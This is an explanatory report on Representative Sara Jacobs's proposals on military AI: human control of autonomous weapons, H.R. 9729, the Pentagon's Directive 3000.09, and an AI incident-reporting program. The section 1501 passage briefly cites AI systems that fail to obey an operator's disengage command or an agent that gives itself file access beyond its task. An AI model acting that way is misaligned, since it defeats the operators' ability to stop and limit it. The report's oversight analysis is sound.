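# Representative Sara Jacobs on military AI and autonomous weapons

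## Who is Sara Jacobs, and how did she come to work on military AI?

Sara Jacobs is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives who has represented part of San Diego, California, since January 2021. She sits on the Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Armed Services Committee, which writes the House's version of the yearly defense law. She has used both positions to press for rules on military artificial intelligence, meaning software that picks out targets, steers weapons or advises the people who decide on the use of force. Her proposals would keep people in control of lethal force and require the Pentagon to account for failures of its AI. Most of them can become law only if they survive a long negotiation in which she has one vote.

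### From peacekeeping to Congress

Jacobs came to military AI through work on conflict rather than engineering. She earned a bachelor's degree in political science from Columbia University in 2011 and a master's in international affairs there in 2012. *JACOBS, Sara (1989-)*, Voteview's copy of her entry in the official congressional directory, places her at the United Nations from 2012 to 2014 and at the State Department from 2014 to 2015. The *Biography* on her congressional office's website lists her posts in the UN's peacekeeping department, the innovation unit of its children's agency UNICEF, and the State Department bureau that deals with conflict and stabilization. She then advised Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign on foreign policy. She also had some experience running a civilian technology project as founding chief executive of Project Connect, a nonprofit that maps schools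 and their internet connections around the world.

Jacobs ran for the House in 2018 and lost in the primary. In 2020 she won the San Diego seat that Susan Davis, a fellow Democrat, was giving up (Horton, *How Democrats took over San Diego's congressional delegation*, 2026). That seat was California's 53rd district. After the state redrew its map, she ran in the 51st in 2022 and has held that seat since.

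The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2020) announced in December of that year that she was the only incoming Democrat nominated to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. She is now the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of its Africa subcommittee. She is also on the Armed Services Committee, though not as a ranking member. Her office's *Committees And Caucuses* page lists her on its subcommittee for intelligence and special operations, a useful position for asking how the military finds the people it strikes. She also helped found the House's Protection of Civilians in Conflict Caucus and is vice chair of an AI working group among the New Democrats, a centrist bloc in her party.

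In January 2026 House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries nominated Jacobs as parliamentarian of the party's Steering and Policy Committee, according to his office's *Leader Jeffries Announces Parliamentarian of Steering & Policy Committee* (2026). That November she won a fourth term. With every precinct reporting on November 6, she had 116,892 votes, or 63.4 percent, to Republican Ricardo Cabrera's 67,348, according to the California Secretary of State's *U.S. House of Representatives District 51* (2026). These figures are not final, because California counts mailed ballots for weeks. Twelve days later, House Democrats chose Lauren Underwood of Illinois over her as caucus vice chair by 143 votes to 118, as Leak reported in *Working-class Underwood tops multimillionaire Jacobs in contest for vice chair* (2026).

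### What one committee member can do

A member in Jacobs's position cannot order the Pentagon to do anything, but she can question officials at hearings, usually for five minutes at a time, and send them further questions in writing. She can ask for briefings, some of them classified. She can also write letters, alone or with colleagues, to put a question on the record, though the department may answer late or vaguely. She can introduce her own bills, but most such bills never reach a vote, and on military matters the practical course is to get the same words into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

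Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades. The act sets defense policy and authorizes spending, while separate appropriations laws provide the money. Because the act is almost certain to pass, members try to attach provisions they could not pass alone. In June 2026, for example, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as described in O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026). Outside groups also seek provisions, and the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asked lawmakers to write protections for safety, ethics and legal obligations into the act for fiscal year 2027 (FY27).

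The House's bill starts in the Armed Services Committee. The chair proposes a text, and members amend it at a meeting called a markup, where Jacobs is entitled to offer amendments. Many pass in bundles, without a separate vote on each. The committee then sends the bill to the full House, where any member may submit amendments. The Rules Committee, which the majority party controls, decides which ones the House considers. Members often submit more than a thousand, and the House doesn't consider most of them.

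Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee writes its own bill. The leaders of the two committees then negotiate one agreed text, often without a formal conference. They can drop a provision that the House adopted by a wide margin, with no recorded vote and sometimes only a line of explanation. Both chambers then vote on the agreed text as it stands. It becomes law if the president signs it or if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

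So the statement that Jacobs "got something into the NDAA" could mean that a committee adopted it, that the House passed it or that it became law. It could also refer to something that was never in the bill. The committee publishes a report along with its bill, and that report includes directive report language, which instructs the Pentagon to do something, usually to brief the committee or study a question by a certain date. This language is much easier to win because neither the Senate nor the president has to agree to it. But it is weaker than bill text, which, once enacted, can bind the department, forbid an action or cut off funds for it. The Pentagon generally complies with report language out of custom and to stay on good terms with the people who will write next year's bill. A briefing to a committee, however, doesn't change any rule about weapons, and the public may never learn what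 officials said in it.

Even bill text varies in force. A "sense of Congress" provision expresses an opinion. A statement of policy carries more weight but may not require anyone to act. A provision's verbs help determine its force, and press releases don't always include them.

### The Pentagon's own rule

When Jacobs arrived in Congress, the Pentagon already had a rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. The directive governs the development, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, an autonomous system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over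 the use of force." This does not require a "human in the loop," meaning a person who must act before each shot. The appropriate level depends on the weapon, the target and the setting. For example, a ship's gun defending against a salvo of missiles may leave no time for individual approvals, whereas a drone hunting for people in a town raises different problems.

The directive also requires a senior review of autonomous weapons, except those in certain exempt categories, before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times, along with the research chief at the first review and the acquisition chief at the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or request further instructions if it can't, and that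 its design limits the likelihood and consequences of failure. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against fast attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

Two features of the directive are relevant to all of Jacobs's proposals. It is department policy, so a secretary of defense can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It also covers only weapons, so a decision-support system that recommends targets to an officer but does not fire on them does not need senior review as an autonomous weapon, however much the officer relies on it.

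### The 2024 task force

Jacobs's first formal assignment on AI covered more than defense. On February 20, 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries named her to a new House task force on AI. Its 24 members were divided equally between the parties, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair.

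Jacobs's statement on joining the task force, in her office's *Rep. Sara Jacobs Named to Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), raised outdated laws, bias and discrimination, and AI's possible use as a tool for "further democratic backsliding." She also wanted the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, to have a voice in how the world governs AI. She did not mention weapons then, but at the December press conference for the task force's report, she said that some autonomous systems could save service members' time and lives and that others could be "incredibly dangerous." The task force was not clearly the cause of this change, since she was also pursuing language on nuclear launch in that year's NDAA. But it did bring her general interest in AI and her committee work on defense together in one document.

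The task force delivered its report on December 17, 2024. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) quotes the report's own count of 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, though the law firm Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* counts 85 recommendations. The national security chapter calls on Congress to focus its oversight on AI used for national security, support more AI training at the Defense Department, monitor autonomous weapons policy and support international cooperation on military AI. The Washington Times (2024) highlighted the call for "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policies and the suggestion that the House Armed Services Committee, on which Jacobs sits, take the lead in holding hearings.

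She said the report recommends that Congress support the Pentagon's policy of "meaningful human control" over a nuclear launch. The policy predates the task force. In its 2022 review of nuclear strategy, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Support from Congress would still have some value, because a later administration could drop that commitment. The standard is much firmer than the one in Directive 3000.09 for conventional arms, and the recommendation does not extend it to them.

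*Rep. Sara Jacobs Secures Key Wins in Bipartisan AI Task Force Report* (2024), a release from her office, credits her with securing principles and recommendations on privacy, bias, transparency, global governance and equitable access, along with "robust oversight of kinetic weapons systems," meaning weapons that do damage by physical force. Members of Congress write such releases to take credit, and a consensus text by 24 people does not show who argued for which sentence. One claim can be compared with her other work, because Jacobs said that the recommendation to give sectoral regulators (agencies that each oversee one field) more tools and expertise mirrored legislation she had been drafting for two years.

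Her argument about the Global South came from her post on the Africa subcommittee. She said that the benefits of AI should reach people everywhere and that no community should be "overlooked, forgotten, or exploited" by it. She concluded that governments and civil society groups from the Global South need a place in any global system for governing AI. The report offers limited support for this. It encourages the United States to help set international standards and to collaborate further abroad, but a government could do both while dealing almost entirely with rich allies.

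That gap fits a wider criticism that the report favored the adoption of AI and recommended little to restrain it. In the Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), Johnson introduced it as part of an effort to keep America ahead. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, by Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), likewise described its proposals as focused on a global race for leadership. On weapons, the criticism seems largely right. The national security chapter recommends that Congress provide oversight, support and continuity, but it does not propose a ban, a reporting duty or a statutory standard of human control. The defense is that a panel split evenly between the parties could publish only what both would sign. Jacobs called the report "a starting point" and said there was a long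 way to go.

She has since backed firmer measures. Her military proposals include amendments on AI failures and an autonomous weapons bill in 2026. On civilian AI, she, Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah and Democrat Don Beyer of Virginia published the outline of a SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026, the day after she lost the leadership vote. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. It would enforce those duties with civil penalties, give the government emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, and allow states to go further. The three members were still taking comments on the bill's text when they released the outline.

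## What human control does she want over autonomous weapons?

Jacobs wants an identifiable person to answer for every use of force by an autonomous weapon, and she wants humans involved before one kills. She has not proposed banning such weapons. The strongest measure with her name on it is a House bill from July 2026. It would not clearly require a person to approve each shot, although its lead sponsor has described it as if it would.

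### Nuclear launch and the waiver notice

She began with nuclear weapons, where the case for a human decision is easiest to make. Section 1638 of the FY25 NDAA, which became law in December 2024, declares it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions." The section does not cover conventional weapons, and because it is a policy statement worded with "should," it does not forbid anything. But it puts Congress behind a commitment that the Biden administration made in 2022 and that the AI task force wanted lawmakers to support.

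Her measure in the FY26 act, signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when the deputy secretary of defense waives the senior review required by Directive 3000.09. The deputy secretary can still grant waivers, and the weapon may already be in the field by the time Congress is notified. An earlier provision, in the FY24 act, gives the Pentagon the same 30 days to report a change to the directive itself.

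Jacobs also asked for a briefing on how humans authorize each use of force.

### Section 1513 and her amendment to it

The House's FY27 bill went further than any of this even before Jacobs amended it. Section 1513 was already in the text that the House Armed Services Committee's cyber and technology subcommittee brought to the June 2026 markup. According to the summary in the committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the section would direct the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the covered uses, including operational planning, target development and weaponeering (matching munitions to targets). Section 1513 would therefore extend the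 policy to decision-support systems, which Directive 3000.09 now leaves out.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change." He said the military had used a lot of such software to plan strikes in its war with Iran. In conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to follow how an AI system reached its plan. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, also favored oversight by Congress, but he worried that the restrictions would not loosen quickly enough as the software improved.

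Section 1513 leaves most of the policy's content to the department. The policy must cover approval, testing, human involvement and auditing, among other things, but the committee's summary gives no minimum for human involvement. Jacobs's amendment (committee Log 6595) would also require the policy to "preserve existing human command responsibility" and include procedures to identify the people "responsible for authorizing, supervising, and terminating such use of force."

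The word "existing" keeps the amendment modest, since American commanders are already accountable for the force they order. The amendment adds a duty to identify those commanders. With an autonomous weapon, different officers may set the search area, order the launch and watch the feed, and each could later blame another.

The House Armed Services Committee placed the amendment in a package with dozens of others from both parties. The committee's list of the package does not record a vote, but committees generally reserve such packages for amendments that neither side opposes. MeriTalk reported that the committee approved the whole bill 44 to 12 on June 4.

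### H.R. 9729, clause by clause

On July 17, 2026, Don Beyer introduced H.R. 9729, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, with Jacobs and Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, as cosponsors. While Section 1513 would order the Pentagon to write a policy, the bill would add a duty to title 10, the permanent body of law on the armed forces. It would require any use of force involving an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system" to be subject to human command responsibility, and would require the secretary of defense to establish procedures to ensure that it is.

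The first clause repeats, almost word for word, Jacobs's amendment from about six weeks earlier. The procedures must identify each commander or operator "responsible for authorizing, supervising, and terminating any such use of force."

Most of the argument is over the second clause, which applies whenever someone decides to use such a system to kill. It requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop," so the Pentagon could choose the least demanding of the three every time. Only a human in the loop would have to act before each shot. Approval could come hours earlier, when a commander signs off on the mission, and oversight could mean a supervisor who watches a screen and can call the weapon off. The clause also applies to the decision to use a system, which is separate from the decision to strike a particular target. And it covers only intentionally lethal purposes, so a government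 lawyer could argue that it excludes a drone sent to destroy a radar, even with a crew inside the radar station.

Under the third clause, for five years after enactment, a commander or operator must verify "any target" using a secondary source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence." If software marks a building as an arms depot, the officer would need other evidence, perhaps an informant's report or a photograph that an analyst has examined. But the wording is loose enough to allow data that AI generated only in part. The restriction may even apply only to the "data," in which case a second AI program's output could serve as the "secondary source." The five years start at enactment, but the bill sets no deadline for the procedures, so a delay by the department would shorten the period in which the check applies.

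None of these duties would apply to US missile defenses, or to other systems designed to stop weapons used against the United States or its forces. The need to respond quickly is a good reason to exempt those systems from the approvals and target checks, but not from the first clause, because the military can record who commands a missile battery long before an attack.

The bill's requirements would apply in addition to those of Directive 3000.09 "or any successor regulation," so a secretary who loosened the directive would still have to obey the statute. Unlike the directive, the bill has no waiver. It also has no penalty and doesn't withhold any money.

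The bill's largest gap is in its definitions. It defines artificial intelligence and autonomous weapon systems, and expressly counts weapons that an operator supervises and can override as autonomous. But it never defines an "artificial intelligence-enabled system," although every requirement covers such systems. Its definition of AI, borrowed from a 2020 law, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. The undefined term could therefore include all the targeting software in section 1513, and perhaps any missile whose seeker recognizes images. However, the new section's heading refers to "weapons systems," which would support excluding software that only advises an officer. The Pentagon would probably decide, since it would write the procedures. Using section 1513's description would close the gap. The confusion extends beyond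 this bill. Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and called for the Pentagon to update its definitions rather than start again.

Finally, the secretary would have a year to report to the armed services committees on the procedures and on how far they had prevented or delayed the use of force. Jacobs expects the procedures to avert mistaken strikes, but the bill does not require a count of how many they averted.

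### The sponsors' case

The sponsors described a stronger bill than the one they introduced. In their joint release, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer said that the bill would ensure a human decision-maker "always remains in the loop," but the second clause makes that optional. The release also says the bill requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," the directive's phrase, and "meaningful human oversight." Neither "judgment" nor "meaningful" appears in the bill. Jacobs kept closer to the text when she said that humans would be "meaningfully involved before" these systems are used for lethal force. A commander who approves a mission in advance is involved before force is used, but how meaningful that involvement is would depend on procedures that nobody has written yet.

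Her reasons also differ from Beyer's. He objected in principle to a machine deciding to kill a person, because it cannot understand the value of a life or answer for a crime. Jacobs argued from consequences, warning of civilian casualties, friendly fire, unintended escalation and "calculations made on faulty data." She said these were not "risks worth taking" when they could end in needless deaths or a war. She also presented the bill as a way to uphold American commitments under international humanitarian law, the law of war.

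The legal argument supports the first clause best. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. People owe those duties, and a court or an investigator can't hold anyone to them without knowing who was in command. But the law does not require that a person fire the weapon.

The argument from error is more vulnerable, because it would count against her position if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton think they may, in *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, published in Small Wars Journal. Wesley is a retired lieutenant general and former deputy commander of Army Futures Command, and Poynton runs a defense technology company, so he has a commercial interest. They cite a comparison by John Murray, a former head of the same command. A young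 soldier who correctly sorted friend from foe on 80 percent of vehicle flash cards could qualify as a tank gunner, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks.

Those numbers are limited evidence of how a weapon would perform in battle, where the enemy hides its vehicles and puts out decoys. Every copy of a program also has the same flaws, so one mistake can recur across a whole fleet. Jacobs's point about escalation doesn't depend on recognition, because a weapon could identify a tank perfectly and still fire on it during a standoff that neither government wanted to turn into a war.

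During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Wesley and Poynton recount, Patriot missile batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two friendly fire incidents, killing three crew members. A Defense Science Board review traced the failures to problems with identification, displays and software, and to operators' trust in the system, among other causes. These failures are close to what Jacobs fears, but H.R. 9729 would exempt the Patriot because it is a missile defense system.

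### A weapon authorized for one hour

Wesley and Poynton offer a good test case for the bill. A commander authorizes an autonomous weapon to attack enemy armored vehicles within a defined area for one hour. The commander sets the boundaries, the rules of engagement, the features that identify a target, the confidence level the software must reach and the conditions for aborting. The system records everything it does. They ask whether that is enough human judgment or whether another person must click "approve" in the final second.

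The first two clauses of H.R. 9729 would probably allow the mission, because an identifiable commander has approved the weapon's use and whoever can abort the mission provides oversight. The target check is harder to satisfy, and the bill doesn't make clear whether "any target" means each vehicle or the class of target in that area. Suppose the weapon finds a previously unseen vehicle 40 minutes into the mission. On the first, strict reading, a person would have to confirm that vehicle from another source before the weapon fired, so the mission as described would be unlawful for the first five years. On the second, reconnaissance before the launch might be enough. The bill's critics mention this clause only in passing, though on the strict reading it comes closest to the rule they fear.

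They fear a rigid requirement for real-time approval. They describe an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and is under fire, with seconds to confirm a target that the machine has already found, tracked and classified. They write that the operator's click to approve may reassure the public but may also "become a ritual." They argue that such a rule could increase civilian deaths, cause American deaths and weaken deterrence, especially against enemies who accept no such limit and can field large swarms of cheap weapons.

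They concede that H.R. 9729 does not impose that rule. Its three alternatives allow for judgment at different points in the chain of command, and its defensive exemptions account for threats that move too fast for a person to approve every engagement. Their objection applies instead to a stricter law, or to Pentagon procedures based on the strictest option.

The warning is sound for approvals in general, though, and some of the bill's supporters share it. Sofia Guerra of Win Without War, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, listed "rubber-stamp approvals" among the ways these systems fail. The bill sets no minimum for the time or information that the approving person must have. Only the target check would make a tired operator look at something besides the machine's answer, and that requirement expires. Jacobs has a partial remedy in a second amendment to section 1513, which calls for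 training in calibrated reliance. That training can teach operators when to doubt the software, but it wouldn't give them more time to act on their doubts.

Wesley and Poynton, who criticize H.R. 9729, would set stricter rules for riskier weapons. Weapons that select human targets or operate in populated areas would need the most direct human review, while those attacking plainly military equipment in a bounded area could have more autonomy. They would also prohibit autonomous nuclear launch and any system whose actions people cannot predict, audit or reconstruct. The bill contains neither prohibition, and its requirements are the same for a drone looking for a man in a city as for one looking for tanks in a desert.

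The International Committee of the Red Cross wants even stricter limits. Since 2021 it has urged governments to adopt binding international rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and any use of autonomous weapons against people. Under such rules, having a supervisor merely watch would not be enough when the target is a person.

### Where the measures stand

The executive branch has begun to revisit its own rule. In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. His memorandum called for a new Directive 3000.09. None appears to have been issued by early December, which would leave the 2023 version in force. Congress will not vote on a new directive, which is the best practical argument for putting some of the rule into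 law.

H.R. 9729 has little chance of passing alone. Barrett also submitted an amendment to the House's NDAA, but it was refused a floor vote. That left section 1513 as the main vehicle in the House. The Senate's counterpart is Mark Kelly's provision on "ultimate human responsibility." Like Jacobs's "command responsibility," that phrase concerns who answers for the use of force and does not necessarily require a human in the loop.

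The NDAA is in unusual trouble. The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill that lacked the votes to pass the Senate. Trump had said he would sign nothing else until that bill reached him.

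The November elections added a dispute over money. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) reported that the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about a cap of $1 trillion, well below the House bill's total. By early December the two chambers did not appear to have published an agreed text. Section 1513, Jacobs's amendments to it and H.R. 9729 will all lapse if the chambers do not finish before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them.

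## How does she want the Pentagon to find and correct AI failures?

Jacobs wants the Pentagon to collect reports of AI failures, correct their causes and tell Congress about them. Her first proposal, in 2023, would have required the department to stop using AI it could not fix. Her latest proposal, which the House passed in July 2026 as part of its defense bill, makes a small change to a reporting program. She opposed that bill in committee, as she had the one before it, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

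### The 2023 amendment

In June 2023 Jacobs offered an amendment to the FY24 NDAA (committee Log 3012), printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc #1* (2023). It would have required the Pentagon to assess whether the AI it used was "functioning responsibly," and to report and fix any that was not. If the fixes failed, the Pentagon would have had to stop using the technology until it had one that worked. The amendment gave the Pentagon 120 days after enactment to start this process and a year to complete it.

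The amendment did not define "responsibly." It would have required the Pentagon to develop criteria, taking into account those it already had, so the department would have judged its AI largely by its own standard. Congress would not have had to write technical thresholds that would soon go out of date, but the duty to stop using a failing system would have applied only after the department decided that the system was failing.

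The amendment was meant to give service members a formal way to report AI errors and biases, including in combat, according to DefenseScoop's *House lawmakers want DOD to create a process for reporting and retiring irresponsible AI*. It would not fully have achieved that aim, because it required the Pentagon to tell troops about the process but not to give them their own reporting channel or protect them from retaliation by superiors.

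The House Armed Services Committee adopted the amendment, but it is unclear what happened to it afterward or whether the Pentagon ever set up such a process. Any process it did set up was not a general system for catching failures. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (Brown, Joe and colleagues, 2026) reported in June 2026 that no federal program comprehensively monitored AI incidents.

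### Eight items in July, one in December

For FY26, Jacobs mostly asked the Pentagon to explain what it was doing with AI. *Rep. Sara Jacobs Votes Against NDAA Due to Lack of Constraints* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, July 2025) lists eight AI provisions she secured during the committee's work on the bill. They include the waiver notice, the briefing on how humans authorize force, a study of AI's use in reducing civilian casualties, and three reports. The reports cover outside companies' AI data centers on military land, the Pentagon's contract with Elon Musk's xAI, and AI decision aids in everyday, non-lethal work.

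The seventh item covered how AI models were influencing national security policy, including the risk of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. It also included a request for a plan to fix any problems the department found. This kind of failure is hard to catch because a policy memo based on a model's faulty summary may look like any other memo, whereas a weapon that misfires leaves evidence.

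The last item would have set rules for AI and cloud contracts, including one barring vendors from training commercial models on government data without explicit permission.

Of the eight AI items in her July release, only the waiver notice appears in the December statement *Rep. Sara Jacobs Votes Against FY26 NDAA* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2025). Some of the other seven may still have taken effect, because directive report language can do so without appearing in the final act, and the July release did not separate such language from bill text. The contract rules are the most likely to have failed, because a restriction on vendors would normally need the force of law.

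According to the December list, she also helped block an attempt to weaken the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who independently checks whether military technology works before troops use it. This protects one of the few offices that could find a fault in an AI system without relying on the people who bought it, though it is not an AI measure.

The FY26 act included a broader plan for testing AI, though Jacobs did not list it as hers. A new Pentagon team must write a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and apply it to major systems by January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold warn that this could leave out some of the most powerful systems, which may have few users.

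### What section 1501 would do

Section 1501 of the House's FY27 bill has no such minimum. It would create one program for the whole department to report, track and correct AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development through operation. The House Armed Services Committee's cyber subcommittee published the text in May 2026 without naming an individual author, and Jacobs later made a nine-word amendment to it. Her office's *Rep. Sara Jacobs Votes Against NDAA Due to Lack of Constraints* (2026) nevertheless lists the program's creation among her achievements. She may have pressed for it in private.

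An AI system would cause a reportable incident in any of these cases:

- It causes unintended operational, safety or security harm.
- It operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits.
- It materially degrades a mission's performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions.
- It behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

The last case covers near misses, which can expose a fault before anyone gets hurt. The program would also cover vulnerabilities, such as one that lets an enemy feed a system false data.

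Two other California Democrats widened the definition of an incident in the same House Armed Services Committee package that carried Jacobs's amendments. George Whitesides added a system that "fails to respond to an operator disengage command," and Ro Khanna added one that "raises concerns regarding system control and autonomy." It is easy to tell whether a system stopped when an operator told it to, but whether it raises concerns depends on who is judging. Khanna's wording could cover an AI agent that gave itself access to files outside its task, though an official who didn't want to report the agent could decide that it raised no concerns.

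The section would require the secretary of defense to mandate "prompt reporting" to a designated official, but it does not specify who must report or set a deadline. A protected channel would let service members, civilian employees and contractors report in good faith. The department could not punish them "on the basis of that report alone," but it could still punish someone for the mistake that the report describes.

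The official would then decide whether each case needs a response across the department, within one program or locally. For a department-wide or program-level case, the official would coordinate whatever the secretary thinks appropriate, such as repairs, new tests or limits on use. Only a department-wide case would require a written correction plan and a check that any fixes in the plan were in place before operational use continued. The plan would not have to include any fixes, so this is weaker than the 2023 amendment, which would have stopped the use of AI that nobody could repair.

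Congress would receive a report each year from 2027 through 2031 with the number of cases, the main trends and the corrections made. Whitesides's amendment would add an account of every incident that killed or injured a service member, including its cause. It would not require an account of incidents that harmed only civilians or allied soldiers.

### When a person accepts a wrong answer

Jacobs's amendment (Log 6657) expands the program's purposes to include discovering risks "arising from human-machine teaming." The committee's description gives inappropriate reliance on AI outputs as an example.

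Suppose software labels a vehicle as an enemy missile launcher. The operator has seen the software get a long run of labels right, so he accepts this one and passes it on. The drone crew sent to attack sees that the vehicle is a friendly fuel truck and calls off the strike. Nobody is hurt, and the software has performed as its testers expected, because they approved it knowing that about one label in 20 would be wrong.

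This probably counts as a near miss, since the crew could easily have destroyed the truck. But the definition depends on how the AI system behaved, and a program manager could argue that it behaved normally and the operator was at fault. Under Jacobs's amendment, the program is meant to find failures of human-machine teaming, so it should record this one. The case for recording it would be stronger if she had also amended the definition of an incident, which still refers only to what the system does.

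If the operator reports the mistake, the official might treat it as a local matter, and section 1501 would require no further response. The best reason to collect the reports in one place is that twenty similar reports from other units would suggest a fault in the display or the training, which no single unit could have seen.

To prevent such mistakes, her amendment (Log 6600) would add training in calibrated reliance to the policy that section 1513 requires for autonomous weapons and targeting software. The committee described the aim as reducing overconfidence, but calibration also means trusting the software when it is reliable. After the episode with the truck, the operator might ignore a correct warning the next day. The amendment does not set a minimum amount of training or require operators to pass a test.

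Another amendment (Log 6663) would require common definitions or categories for AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms, including "systems with agentic capabilities," which can carry out a series of steps on their own. If two commands file the same failure under different names, nobody may notice that it has happened twice. The amendment is attached to section 1512, which aims to put new AI on those platforms within 30 days of its public release. But that section does not cover platforms built for a single program or mission, so the common terms might never apply to the targeting software that mislabeled the truck.

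### The contractors' objection

Brown and colleagues, whose law firm Wiley advises government contractors, call the program's definitions "incredibly broad." They point out that the proposal leaves "harm" undefined and is unclear about who must report. They also think companies may hesitate to share unfinished models with the Pentagon if every weakness could lead to a report.

The objection is partly right, even though contractors have an interest in a narrower rule. Section 1501 covers systems still in development, when software is full of weaknesses. Reporting every weakness would make the serious ones hard to find, but letting each company choose its own threshold would make the yearly totals hard to interpret. Congress could address most of the objection by requiring reports only once a system enters operational testing or use.

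The program has gone further than most of Jacobs's ideas. It was in the bill the House passed on July 22, and Basumallik and colleagues list AI incident reporting among the subjects of the House and Senate committees' FY27 bills. On August 31, Jacobs, Whitesides and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran also introduced it as a separate bill. Jacobs warned that AI failures at the Pentagon "could even pull the United States into a war," according to her office's *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures* (2026). The separate bill is unlikely to pass on its own, but it gives the program a Republican sponsor and gives all three members a text to reintroduce if NDAA negotiators drop section 1501.

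### AI in the Pentagon's reports to Congress

Congress would learn about these failures mainly from the Pentagon's own reports, which officials may now write with the help of AI. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jacobs, 2026) would require the department to disclose whether and how it used generative AI to prepare each report or briefing it gives Congress. Jacobs submitted the amendment in June for the House's debate on the FY27 bill. It is unclear whether the Rules Committee allowed a vote on it.

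The proposal would not forbid any use of AI, but officials would have to disclose even minor use. An official who used a chatbot to shorten one paragraph would have to disclose that, as would one who let it write the whole assessment. As more officials use AI, Congress will learn very little from a bare "yes." The requirement to explain how they used it is more useful, because a committee could then ask whether anyone had checked the facts.

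### Her questions about Anthropic

Jacobs has also questioned how the Pentagon treats the companies that supply its AI. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked for assurances that the military would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons. The talks broke down, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. He told Congress that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available," according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*.

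Jacobs challenged that claim at a House Armed Services hearing on March 4, where Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, testified *On the State of the Defense Industrial Base* (2026). Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on Anthropic blacklist and AI procurement rules* (2026) describes their exchange. The article was written by AI software and misspells Duffey's name, so its quotations may be inaccurate.

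By that account, Jacobs said Congress had created the power for use against foreign adversaries such as the Chinese company Huawei. She asked whether the department had considered a narrower step, such as canceling the contract or issuing new procurement guidance. She also pointed out that OpenAI had a classified Pentagon contract with similar restrictions, and argued that punishing one company for terms the department accepted from another would be retaliation.

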